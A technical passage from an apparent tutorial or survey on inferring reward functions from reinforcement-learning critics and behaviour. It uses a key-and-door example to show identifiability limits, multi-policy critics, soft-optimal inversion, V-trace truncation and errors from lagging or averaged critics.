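Here λ is the weight on the entropy bonus and f can be any function of the state. The agent's behaviour determines the logarithm but not f. For the true reward, f is the agent's value function with the bonus included. In the example, f is about 7.102 at Start and 9 at Key. For "fetch", the formula then gives −0.002 + 7.102 − 8.1 = −1, which is the true reward.

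Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) had already characterised these rewards in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They also show that behaviour under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterisation to much more general state and action spaces, where rewards may also differ on events of probability zero.

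With 1,000 states, 10 actions and rewards of the form r(s,a), there are 10,000 unknown rewards. The state values of a known policy give one equation per state, which leaves nine free numbers per state, or 9,000 in total. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) finds that soft-optimal behaviour leaves one free number per state, or 1,000 in this example, and that optimal behaviour leaves as many as there are state-action pairs, or 10,000. Optimal behaviour restricts the rewards through inequalities, which narrow their range without fixing any of them.

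| Known exactly | What it fixes at Start (c = 1) | Free numbers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | "fetch" gives −1, "leave" gives +1 | 0 |
| Soft-optimal behaviour | "fetch" is better by 6.1 | 1,000 |
| State values of a known policy | the two rewards average 0 | 9,000 |
| Optimal behaviour | "fetch" is at least as good | 10,000 |

State values and soft-optimal behaviour thus reveal different things. As an extreme example, shaping the key-and-door rewards with the state values themselves as the potential makes every new state value V − V = 0. "Fetch" then gives a reward of 3.05, "leave" gives −3.05, and every other step gives 0. Inverting the critic correctly returns an expected reward of 0 in every state, but fetching the key is still better than leaving by 6.1, and a soft-optimal agent's choices would show this.

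Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive number. Soft-optimal behaviour therefore determines the whole ranking, though not the value of any policy in it. A state-value critic gives the exact value of one policy but not the ranking of the others. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of information leaves less ambiguity than either does alone when each excludes rewards that the other allows. That condition holds here, so suitable extra data can recover the action dependence that the critic lacks.

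## Extra information that restores the dependence on actions

Determining r(s,a) for every action in a state requires as many independent facts as there are actions. The critic of a known policy provides one. At Start, the critic of the 50/50 policy gives an average reward of 0, so one more independent fact would determine both rewards.

### Restricting the form of the reward

If the reward depends only on the state, r̂ is already the designer's whole rule. This holds even if the dynamics are random and the policy is bad, as long as we know the policy's action probabilities. Methods that start from behaviour need more assumptions. Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell an expert's steps from those of the current policy and builds a reward from the classifier's score. This method recovers a state-only reward only if transitions are deterministic,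 the states are suitably connected and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

Inverting one critic can't confirm that the reward is state-only, because the inversion turns any list of values into a state-only reward. But the choices of a soft-optimal agent can show that the assumption is false, as in the key-and-door example. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits such an agent only if differences in next-state value account for all its preferences between actions. If both actions at Start had the same reward and the entropy bonus had a weight of 1, the log odds of fetching would be 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. They are actually 6.1, and the shortfall of 2 is the difference between the two actions' rewards.

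A milder restriction lets the reward depend on the action, but only through a few known quantities. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) use a model of an investing firm with 400 states and 20 possible investment rates. Its reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, so three weights replace 8,000 separate rewards. They infer the weights from behaviour. A critic would give 400 equations for the same three unknowns, which is enough to determine them unless the policy's averages of the three quantities are linearly dependent across states. If the true reward included a term missing from the list, the fit would attribute that term's rewards to the listed quantities.

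### Critics of several policies

A second critic, trained on the same rewards under a different policy, gives a second average of the same unknowns. Suppose the new policy fetches the key with probability 0.8. Its exact value at Start is 0.8 × 7.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.88, and the other values stay the same. The inversion returns 5.88 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 9 = −0.6. With f for the reward of "fetch" and l for that of "leave", the two critics give

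- 0.5f + 0.5l = 0
- 0.8f + 0.2l = −0.6

The first equation gives l = −f, so the second becomes 0.6f = −0.6. The rewards are therefore f = −1 and l = +1, as in the original table.

In general, policy i contributes the equation r̂_i(s) = Σ_a π_i(a|s) r(s,a). Recovering the rewards of all ten actions in a ten-action state requires ten policies whose action probabilities in that state are linearly independent, meaning that no policy's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. A third policy that fetched with probability 0.65 would add no information at Start, because its equation is the average of the two above. The reward for an action that none of the policies takes remains unknown however many critics there are.

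Software will still return an answer when there are too few critics to determine the rewards. Letcher and colleagues solve a similar stacked system for unknown dynamics with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which replaces the matrix inverse and also works when equations are missing or redundant. They prove that their method keeps its initial guess wherever the equations don't determine the answer. The same would happen with rewards. Given only the 50/50 critic and an initial guess of 3 for "fetch" and 1 for "leave", the solution nearest the guess is 1 and −1. It fits the critic exactly, but the preference for fetching comes entirely from the guess.

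Having enough policies doesn't guarantee a usable answer either. If p₁ and p₂ are the two policies' probabilities of fetching, subtracting one equation from the other gives

f − l = (r̂₂ − r̂₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Any error in the numerator has a larger effect when the policies are close together. The table shows this effect when the second recovered reward is 0.05 too high and the true difference is −2.

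| Probabilities of "fetch" | Exact recovered rewards | Error multiplied by | f − l with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 1 | −1.95 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0 and −0.6 | 3.3 | −1.83 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0 and −0.2 | 10 | −1.5 |
| 0.50 and 0.52 | 0 and −0.04 | 50 | +0.5 |

In the last row the sign is wrong, so "fetch" appears to have the higher reward. This case is a problem in practice because the most easily available policies are successive checkpoints of one training run, which tend to differ only slightly. With more than two actions, the number to check is the smallest singular value of the matrix of action probabilities, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a list of rewards. Errors can grow by a factor of up to the reciprocal of this value.

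Errors that both critics share affect the inferred difference much less. If both overestimate Key by 0.5, the recovered rewards for the checkpoints at 0.50 and 0.52 are −0.225 and −0.274, and the inferred difference is −2.45. Its error is only 0.9 times the error at Key. The inversion subtracts Key's value in proportion to the probability of fetching, so the shared error shifts the gap between the two rewards in proportion to the change in that probability, and dividing by the change cancels it out.

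Checkpoints of one network probably share some of their errors, but a critic that lags behind its policy makes a different error at each checkpoint. When the probability of "fetch" rises to 0.52, the value of Start should rise from 4.05 to 4.17. If the critic's entry is still 4.05, the unchanged value implies that the two actions have equal action values, so the inferred reward for "fetch" is 8.1 lower than the reward for "leave".

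### A policy that is optimal for the reward

A single critic reveals more if we know that its policy is optimal. Every action the policy takes then has an action value equal to V*(s), the value of the state under optimal behaviour, and no other action has a higher one. Since an action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value expected next,

r(s,a) = V*(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) for the actions the policy takes,

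r(s,a) ≤ V*(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) for the others.

*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the rewards compatible with an expert by the same condition on the advantage, the action value minus the state value. If an action had a positive advantage, the expert could do better by deviating. For fixed-length tasks, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the inequality into an equation by subtracting an unknown non-negative number for each action the expert avoids.

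With the original rewards, the optimal policy always fetches the key, and the value of Start is 7.1. The reward for "fetch" is therefore exactly 7.1 − 8.1 = −1. For "leave", we learn only that the reward is at most 7.1, while the true reward is 1. By the same reasoning, if smashing the door at Door ends the run, its reward is at most 10, which rules out 1,000 but not −1,000.

We have no lower bound unless we know the smallest reward the designer could have used. Data from worse agents can help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding sub-optimal experts to an optimal one can significantly shrink the set of compatible rewards. With critics, any policy that sometimes leaves gives an equation containing l, which we can solve for l because f is already known.

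The equality depends on the policy being optimal, so it fails for any policy that sometimes takes inferior actions in order to explore. For the 50/50 policy, it gives rewards of 4.05 − 8.1 = −4.05 for "fetch" and 4.05 for "leave". These are the rewards of the ±c example at c = 4.05, the only case in which both actions are equally good and mixing them is optimal. A weaker and safer assumption is that no action's value exceeds the policy's state value by more than ε. Then, for every action, r(s,a) is at most V^π(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) + ε. This gives only an upper bound on each reward.

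### A soft-optimal policy and its soft value

A soft-optimal policy takes every action with nonzero probability, so it can turn all of these bounds into equations. Its temperature τ is the weight on the entropy bonus, written λ in the previous section. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the matching soft value to include future entropy bonuses along with the rewards.

The derivation starts with the choice in one state. The agent picks probabilities q_a to maximise

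Σ_a q_a Q(s,a) − τ Σ_a q_a log q_a

where Q(s,a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted soft value expected next. The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the maximum a small shift of probability between two actions can't change the total. That requires Q(s,a) − τ log q_a to be the same for every action. Call this common number V. Then q_a = exp((Q(s,a) − V)/τ), and putting q back into the expression shows that its maximum is V itself, so V is the soft value of the state. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log π(a|s), and writing out Q(s,a) gives

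r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

This is the formula from the previous section, due to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), with the unknown function f replaced by the soft value, which a soft critic supplies. At a temperature of 1, the soft value of Start is 7.102 and the probability of leaving is about 0.0022, whose logarithm is −6.102. The reward for "leave" is therefore −6.102 + 7.102 − 0 = 1.

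Cao and colleagues prove that any policy with positive probabilities, paired with any value function, is soft-optimal for exactly one reward. The formula therefore always returns a consistent reward, with no sign of error when the assumptions are false. An incorrect temperature is enough to make that reward wrong. If the true temperature is 1 and we assume 2, the inferred difference f − l is 2 × 6.1 − 8.1 = 4.1 instead of −2.

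### Ordinary critics beside stochastic policies

The soft formula applies only to critics whose training targets include entropy, and not every method with an entropy bonus trains its critic this way. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) separates two uses of entropy. A3C, PPO and MPO, three common actor-critic methods, use it only when they update the policy, so their critics estimate ordinary values. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also adds it to the critic's training targets. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) makes a similar comparison for policy-gradient methods. The standard method with an entropy bonus and its soft version have the same loss function and differ only in whether the value targets include entropy.

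The difference between soft and ordinary values matters most when the policy is fairly random. At a temperature of 5, a soft-optimal agent fetches the key 77% of the time. The soft value of Start is 8.39, but the ordinary value of the same policy is 5.71. Putting the ordinary value into the formula gives rewards of −3.68 for "fetch" and −1.68 for "leave". Both are too low by 2.68, the entropy bonus at Start, but their difference is still −2. In larger environments the errors can differ between actions, because some actions lead to states with more entropy ahead. The errors are always a form of potential shaping, so they distort the rewards but not the agent's preferences.

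A stochastic policy also isn't necessarily soft-optimal. It may be only partly trained, or random only because the training method adds noise. For the 50/50 policy at a temperature of 1, even the correct entropy-inclusive value of 4.74 gives the wrong rewards, −4.05 and 4.05, because under soft optimality equal probabilities would imply equal action values.

SAC comes closest to meeting the conditions, but its temperature usually changes during training. Yu and colleagues report that the official implementation starts the temperature at 1 and adjusts it to reach a target entropy. In a small test environment, they found that SAC's value estimates rose far above the correct values before coming down, so a critic saved partway through training may not match any single temperature.

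In the same test environment, the entropy bonus can outweigh the task's own reward. The agent moves along a chain of five positions and receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right-hand end, where the run stops. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, the entropy bonus is initially about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 for each step it stays in the chain, and SAC hardly ever learned to finish. Inverting an accurate critic of that early policy with the ordinary formula would return about +0.09 per step, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the designer rewards staying in the chain.

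Yu and colleagues recommend either removing entropy from the critic's targets or normalising it to an average of zero. In their larger experiments, policies trained without entropy in the critic performed as well as or better than those trained with it. Either change makes the critic suit the ordinary inversion better and the soft formula worse.

### Combining an ordinary critic with soft-optimal behaviour

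An ordinary critic can still help if the agent's choices are soft-optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that such behaviour determines a unique r(s,a) once we also know the average reward in each state under some reference policy μ, which need not be the soft-optimal one. The paper lists a known value function for μ as one way to get that average, using the same subtraction as the inversion.

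To see how the pieces fit, average the soft formula over μ's actions. The left-hand side becomes μ's state-level expected reward, which also equals V^μ − γP_μV^μ. Setting the two expressions equal and writing D for the soft value minus V^μ gives

D(s) = −τ Σ_a μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σ_s′ P_μ(s,s′) D(s′)

This is an ordinary Bellman equation for μ, with the first term in place of the reward. Everything in that term is known, so we can solve for D, add it to the critic and use the soft formula.

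This example uses the original 50/50 critic and a separate soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 1. The first term, at Start, is −0.5 × (−0.002 − 6.102) = 3.052. The terms at Key and Door are 0 because each has only one action, so D(Start) is 3.052. Adding the critic's 4.05 gives the soft value of 7.102, and the formula then returns −1 for "fetch" and +1 for "leave". If μ is the soft-optimal policy, D is its expected discounted entropy bonus. At a temperature of 5, this bonus is the 2.68 missing from the ordinary value.

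The method is sensitive to rare actions. In 1,000 recorded visits to Start, this agent would leave about twice. Seeing one departure instead of two changes the estimated log π by 0.69 and the inferred difference between the rewards by the same amount. Access to the policy network removes this problem because the probabilities can be read directly. The temperature still has to be known, and the agent has to be soft-optimal for its actual reward. Otherwise, as stated in the paper, the recovered reward is well defined but may differ from the actual one.

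### Environments with different dynamics

None of the methods so far can separate the outcomes of a single action. In the vault-and-closet example, every policy that opens the door earns the same average reward for it. A critic from a second environment with different odds can separate them, provided that the designer's rule is the same in both. If the inversion returns 10 at even odds and 18 when the vault has probability 0.9, then

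- 0.5v + 0.5k = 10
- 0.9v + 0.1k = 18

where v and k are the rewards for the vault and the closet. The solution is 20 and 0. Had the second critic given 10 again, both rewards would be 10. An action with more possible outcomes needs more environments, and nearly equal odds multiply errors just as nearly equal policies do. Here the factor is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

If the reward has the form r(s,a), changing the dynamics or the discount while keeping the policy gives no new information about how the reward depends on the action. The recovered reward is an average over actions with weights π(a|s), and neither change affects those weights. But if the agent retrains in the new environment, its action probabilities will probably change, and the new critic then adds an equation, as any other policy's critic would.

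By contrast, a soft-optimal agent's choices depend on both the dynamics and the discount, so we can separate immediate from delayed rewards by seeing how those choices change when the discount does. Suppose we know that walking from Key to Door gives 0 and want to find f − l and the reward R for opening the door. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of fetching are f − l + γ²R. They are 6.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 at γ = 0.5. Subtracting gives 0.56R = 5.6, so R is 10 and f − l is −2.

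Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether two such agents' environments or discounts differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Requiring both agents' formulas to give the same reward produces a set of equations for the two unknown value functions. The test checks whether the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where the rank is the number of independent equations. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The rank condition also held in a grid of 100 cells, both when the two agents faced different amounts of random movement and when they had different discounts.

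The test is less reliable with estimated dynamics, because tiny errors can make redundant equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix and |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and a larger discount of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε.

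Rolland and colleagues prove that in environments with an exogenous variable, some rewards can't be recovered from behaviour in any number of environments. An exogenous variable changes independently of the agent's actions and of the other variables, like the wind in a grid world. In their windy grid of 400 states, observing more than four experts didn't help further. A designer could add 5 to every reward in a north wind without changing any decision, because the agent can't influence the wind. But the extra 5 would raise the state values, so inverting one accurate critic would recover it.

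## When the policy behind the critic is unknown or changing

The inversion needs the transition matrix of the policy whose returns the critic estimates, but an investigator may not have that policy. The saved policy and critic may come from different points in training, or the critic may have learned from data produced by many policies.

### Inverting with the wrong policy

Suppose the critic gives the exact values of π, but we invert it with another policy, π′. We then compute V^π − γP_π′V^π instead of V^π − γP_πV^π. The difference between the two is the spurious reward:

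γ(P_π − P_π′)V^π

If we assume the agent fetches the key with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expected next value at Start becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The inversion then returns 4.05 − 0.9 × 8.1 = −3.24, while the true average is 0. Key and Door are unaffected because the agent has only one action there.

The result also differs from the average reward under the assumed policy, which is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. It is 2.44 lower because of the actions' advantages (action value minus state value). Under the 50/50 policy, these are 3.05 for "fetch" and −3.05 for "leave", so their mean under π′ is 0.9 × 3.05 − 0.1 × 3.05 = 2.44. In general, inverting V^π with π′ returns r_π′ minus this mean advantage, so the recovered rewards are too low if π′ is an improved version of π.

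We can bound the spurious reward without knowing π exactly. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Moving probability from one next state to another changes the expected next value by at most the difference between the highest and lowest values there. Hence

|spurious reward at s| ≤ γ × (total variation distance between the next-state distributions) × (range of V^π over the possible next states)

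At Start the distance is 0.4 and the range is 9, so the bound is 0.9 × 0.4 × 9 = 3.24, which equals the error above. With more than two next states, the bound can be larger than the error, because some of the probability may move between states of similar value. Using the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the formula also gives a valid bound, since that distance is never smaller than the one between their next-state distributions.

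### When nothing is known about the policy

Let m(s,a) be the expected critic value after action a in state s. A policy averages these numbers, so by choosing the policy we can produce any expected next value between the smallest and the largest m(s,a). The state-level expected reward can therefore lie anywhere from

V(s) − γ max_a m(s,a) to V(s) − γ min_a m(s,a)

| State | Expected next values | Rewards consistent with the critic |
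|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 for "fetch", 0 for "leave" | −4.05 to 4.05 |
| Key | 10 | 0 |
| Door | 0 | 10 |

Every reward in an interval is possible, because the Bellman equation holds with that reward under some policy. The policy can be set independently in each state, so every combination of rewards from the intervals is also possible.

The critic determines the reward wherever all actions lead to the same expected next value, even if they lead to different states. For example, if the agent could carry the key through either of two rooms with equal values, the reward at Key would have only one possible value. Elsewhere, the width of the interval of possible rewards is γ times the difference between the best and worst expected next values. If a robot chooses 50 actions per second, each action can change the next value only slightly, so the intervals are narrow. But the rewards per step are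 also small, so an interval may still be too wide to show whether a reward is positive or negative.

Partial knowledge of the policy narrows the intervals. If exploration gives every action a probability of at least 0.1, the interval at Start shrinks to [−3.24, 3.24].

Knowing something about the rewards helps in the same way, and it also constrains the policy. If every reward except those at Door is between −1 and 1, the average reward at Start must be in that range too, so the probability of fetching is between 0.38 and 0.62. If we know the average is exactly 0, the probability must be 0.5. With three or more actions, one known average still leaves several policies possible.

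### Estimating the policy from logged actions

If we have a log of the critic's own policy, we can estimate its action probabilities by counting actions. Over n visits to Start, the observed fraction of fetches has a typical error of 0.5/√n. The two next values differ by 8.1 after discounting, so the typical reward error is 4.05/√n. Averaging over sampled next states gives the same error here because each action has only one outcome. When outcomes are random but we know their probabilities, counting actions is more accurate because only the choice of action adds noise.

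Some training systems save the policy's action probabilities, so an investigator with those records doesn't have to estimate them. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a distributed system in which the machines that collect data send these probabilities along with the states, actions and rewards.

When states rarely repeat, counting fails, and the usual method is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the logged state-action pairs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a known guarantee for this method. Given T samples and a finite set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the true one, the squared total variation distance between the fitted and true policies is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/T, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 samples and a δ of 0.05, the bound gives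 a distance of at most about 0.058. A distance that large at Start would allow a reward error of 0.47. The guarantee bounds only an average over the states that the policy visits, so the error in a rarely visited state can be much larger.

If the agent was still learning, each policy may have produced only one short run. One can pool B successive runs, but they come from slightly different policies. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the squared distance to the first policy by

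4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where T is now the number of samples per run and ε is the largest distance between consecutive policies. Pooling shrinks the middle term and increases the other two. With 100 samples per run, γ = 0.9 and the same candidates, the guarantee for a single run is 0.34. Pooling 14 runs lowers the bound to 0.09 if ε is 0.0001. But if ε is 0.01, pooling just two runs raises it to 0.70. The proof also assumes that the policies are independent of one another, which is doubtful for an agent whose every policy is an update of the last.

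### How the training rule selects a policy

A log is useful only if it comes from the policy whose values the critic estimates, and the training rule determines which policy that is. The temporal-difference update in the first section uses the reward and next state that followed a logged action, so it estimates the values of the behaviour policy, which generated the data.

Many methods average targets that use one, two, three or more observed rewards before switching to the critic's estimate, with a parameter λ setting the weights. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRACE* that with exact regression the critic still converges to the behaviour policy's values for every λ. That policy's exact values equal the expected target at every length, and therefore any average of those expected targets, so λ affects only the speed of convergence.

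A critic trained on fresh data estimates the values of the policy that collected the latest batch. The saved policy may already include an update made from that batch, so the saved critic and policy can be slightly mismatched even in ordinary on-policy training.

Other methods train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train robots on a buffer that mixes runs of old policies, demonstrations and human corrections. They define the data policy as the distribution of logged actions in each state. It may not match any policy that controlled the robot from start to finish. An action-value critic describes the data policy if its target uses the next logged action, and the current policy if its target samples the next action from that policy. A state-value critic can't be switched to the current policy this way, because the first reward and next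 state in its target already depend on the logged action.

A state-value critic can correct for this with importance weights, which give more influence to actions that the target policy, π, takes more often than the behaviour policy, μ. Espeholt and colleagues introduced V-trace, which caps these weights to limit noise. Its one-step version is

V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + αρ[R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)], with ρ = min(ρ̄, π(a|s)/μ(a|s))

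where ρ̄ is the cap. The cap changes the policy that the critic describes. Averaged over the behaviour policy's actions, each bracket has the weight μ(a|s) × ρ = min(ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s)). The average update is zero when the brackets, weighted this way, sum to zero. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, and the condition becomes the Bellman equation of a truncated policy:

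π_ρ̄(a|s) = min(ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄μ(b|s), π(b|s))

Espeholt and colleagues prove that V-trace converges to this policy's values when the critic is a table, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the data visit every state infinitely often. Multi-step targets also use a product of weights, each capped at a second limit, c̄, which affects only the speed of convergence.

The table shows the exact results for a behaviour policy that fetches with probability 0.5 and a target policy that fetches with probability 0.9.

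| Cap ρ̄ | Probability of "fetch" under π_ρ̄ | Critic at Start | Reward when inverted with π_ρ̄ | Reward when inverted with the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.05 | 0 | −3.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 5.36 | −0.43 | −1.93 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 6.08 | −0.67 | −1.21 |
| 1.8 or more | 0.9 | 6.49 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The fourth column gives the correct average reward for each truncated policy. To compute it, an investigator needs both original policies and the cap. A V-trace critic describes the target policy only if the cap exceeds every ratio between the two policies.

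Variants of V-trace also require working out which policy matches the critic. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) analyses α-trace, which replaces each capped weight with a weighted average of that weight and 1. This is equivalent to V-trace with a different cap and a target policy that mixes π and μ. If the average counts both terms equally and the original cap is 1, the matching policy in our example fetches with probability 0.625. *Align and Filter* (2026) uses V-trace to estimate advantages once, for the learner's policy at the start of an update phase, and keeps them fixed while the policy changes. The matching policy is then a truncated version of that starting policy.

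### Critics that lag behind their policy

Large training systems often collect data and update the policy at the same time on different machines, so the data come from a policy several updates old. If we invert the lagging critic with the new policy, each state's recovered reward is too low by the new policy's mean advantage, as in the 0.9 example. Under the new policy, the recovered rewards have an expected discounted total of V_old(s₀), the critic's value at the first state, while the true rewards have a total of V_new(s₀). The expected discounted total of the errors is therefore V_old(s₀) − V_new(s₀). In the 0.9 example, this is 4.05 − 6.49 = −2.44, all of it at Start.

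Zhao and colleagues estimate this gap in language-model training, where each action is a token and a verifier scores the finished answer. On a mathematics task with data from a policy five versions old, the current policy's average score after step 170 was 0.06 to 0.08 higher than the behaviour policy's. If the critic had fully converged to the behaviour policy's values, inverting it with the current policy would produce spurious rewards totalling −0.06 to −0.08 per answer. Over 1,000 tokens, that averages less than 0.0001 per token in magnitude. They also find that the gap is largest near the beginning of an answer, where the most tokens remain to be chosen.

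A critic's lag behind its policy doesn't necessarily grow during training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) tests a value estimator that takes the language model's internal states as input and updates online. Every 40 steps, the paper compares the estimator's predictions with the average reward of eight new answers per prompt. The mean error and the correlation stayed stable as the policy improved. This is evidence against a growing lag, though a constant lag would also leave the error stable.

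If the critic lags behind the policy, inverting it with the old policy produces no spurious reward. If we have several saved policies but don't know which one matches the critic, known rewards can help us identify it. Suppose we know that fetching from Start gives −1 and the other action gives +1, and the candidate policies fetch with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their true average rewards at Start would be 0, −0.4 and −0.8, but inverting the critic with each policy gives 0, −1.62 and −3.24, so only the first candidate matches. A critic that is only partly updated may not match any of them.

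Recomputing the critic's outputs doesn't necessarily remove the lag. *AcceRL* (2026), a system for training robot policies, recalculates state values during each update so that its advantage estimates use the latest critic. But if the critic's training targets follow logged actions without importance weights, then by Zhao and colleagues' result the critic still converges to the behaviour policy's values.

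V-trace would correct the targets, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it works badly when the only reward comes at the end of a long answer. A short target doesn't reach the reward, so it relies on the critic's existing estimates. A target long enough to reach the reward multiplies it by one capped weight per token. If the logarithm of each weight averages −0.001, the product after 10,000 tokens is about 0.00005, so the reward barely affects the target. This is consistent with Espeholt and colleagues' theorem, which concerns where training eventually converges, because a critic can still be far from that point when training stops.

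BRACE, Zhao and colleagues' method, multiplies weights over at most 100 tokens and then uses the logged outcome without further correction. The weights pull the critic towards the truncated policy's values, while the uncorrected outcome pulls it towards the behaviour policy's. The critic ends up between the two, so inverting it with either policy can leave some spurious reward.

Functional critics avoid the problem by taking the policy as an input. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, explain that an ordinary critic has to relearn its values whenever the policy changes, while a functional critic can generalise across policies. To invert one, we choose a policy and use it both as the critic's input and in the transition matrix. The recovered rewards are only as accurate as the critic's estimates for that policy, which may be poor if the policy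 differs greatly from those the critic was trained on.

### Critics that average over several policies

Averaging the outputs of critics from several checkpoints gives a function that may not match any one policy. Let policy i have transition matrix P_i, expected rewards r_i and values V_i, and let a bar mark the average over policies. Averaging their Bellman equations gives

V̄ = r̄ + γ mean(P_iV_i)

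If we invert V̄ with the average matrix P̄, we subtract γP̄V̄ and get

V̄ − γP̄V̄ = r̄ + γ mean[(P_i − P̄)(V_i − V̄)]

The first term is the expected reward under the average policy, which is what we want. The second is a covariance that is positive when the policies that go to a state more often also have higher values there.

In the original key-and-door example, this term is zero because all policies have the same values at Key, Door and End. Suppose the agent could also throw the key away at Key, ending the run with a reward of 0. An early policy fetches the key with probability 0.2 and, once it has the key, walks to the door half the time. A late policy fetches the key with probability 0.8 and then always walks to the door.

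| | Early policy | Late policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "fetch" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of Key | 4.5 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Value of Start | 1.41 | 5.88 | 3.645 |

Inverting the average critic at Start gives 3.645 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 6.75 = 0.61, while the true average reward is 0. The error equals the covariance term, 0.9 × 0.3 × 2.25 = 0.61. Start looks rewarding only because the agent learned to fetch the key while it was also learning to use it. An improving agent will often learn both together, so positive errors are likely.

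The extra term is zero at a state if the policies have the same next-state distribution there, or if their values differ by the same amount at every possible next state. It is also small for similar policies, because it is a product of these two differences. If both differences in the example were a tenth as large, the spurious reward would be a hundredth as large, about 0.006. The error from a lagging critic is a product of the change in the policy and the values themselves, so it would shrink only to a tenth of its size.

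Training on pooled returns also averages over policies, but it weights each policy by how often it visits a state. If both policies contribute equally many runs from Start, four-fifths of the visits to Key come from the late policy. The critic's value there is then 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 6.75, and the inversion at Start gives the correct reward, 3.645 − 0.45 × 8.1 = 0. This works whenever only one path leads to each state, as in language generation, where the state includes all earlier tokens. At Key, we must also weight the policies' action probabilities by visits, which gives a probability of 0.9 for walking to the door.

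The error can reappear if different paths lead to the same state. If half of all runs began at Key, the pooled returns would give Key a value of 7.2, and inversion would give Start a spurious reward of 0.41. One-step temporal-difference learning on the same data would give Start a value of 3.24 instead of 3.645. Because 3.24 is the exact value under the data policy, inverting with that policy would give Start a reward of 0.

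In practice, replay targets can be harder to interpret because they often contain older critics' estimates. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that such stale returns may add a bias that grows with the number of past batches, so the paper trains the critic only on the latest batch in its main experiments. Using the whole buffer gave at most a marginal improvement in final performance, on one robot-arm task. The latest-batch critic is also easier to invert because a single policy generated its data.

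### Learning rewards from an agent that is still learning

Changes in the policy can also provide information about the reward, because they reflect what the agent has learned. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) studies an observer who sees a sequence of policies and tries to find the reward that explains the updates between them.

Suppose the agent at Start stores the log odds of fetching and updates them by gradient ascent on the value of Start. If p is the probability of fetching, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two action values. For the 50/50 policy, this is 0.25 × 6.1 = 1.525. A step size of 0.1 raises the log odds from 0 to 0.15 and the probability to 0.538. An observer who knows the step size can work backward from the update to the difference of 6.1. Subtracting the difference in discounted next values, 8.1, gives f − l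 = −2, where f and l are the rewards of "fetch" and "leave". One exact policy update and the critic's average of 0 together determine both rewards. If the observer assumed half the true step size, the inferred action-value difference would double and f − l would have the wrong sign, as it did with the wrong temperature in the previous section.

Sivakumar and colleagues apply this idea without access to the agent's policy parameters. They clone a policy from each bundle of runs and train a neural network to find rewards that explain the differences between successive clones. They assume that the agent uses the policy-gradient method REINFORCE with a known learning rate, and they test the method on simple motion-planning problems. Their update formula multiplies each change to the policy by the immediate reward, whereas standard REINFORCE uses the total later return. For an agent trained with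 standard REINFORCE, the fitted rewards would therefore mix immediate and future rewards.

An observer who doesn't know the learning rule can infer much less. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, first assume only that the agent has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed policy goes to zero. An observer can then learn which action is best but not the sizes of the rewards. For any inference method, there is some no-regret agent for which the total error in the inferred rewards grows in proportion to time.

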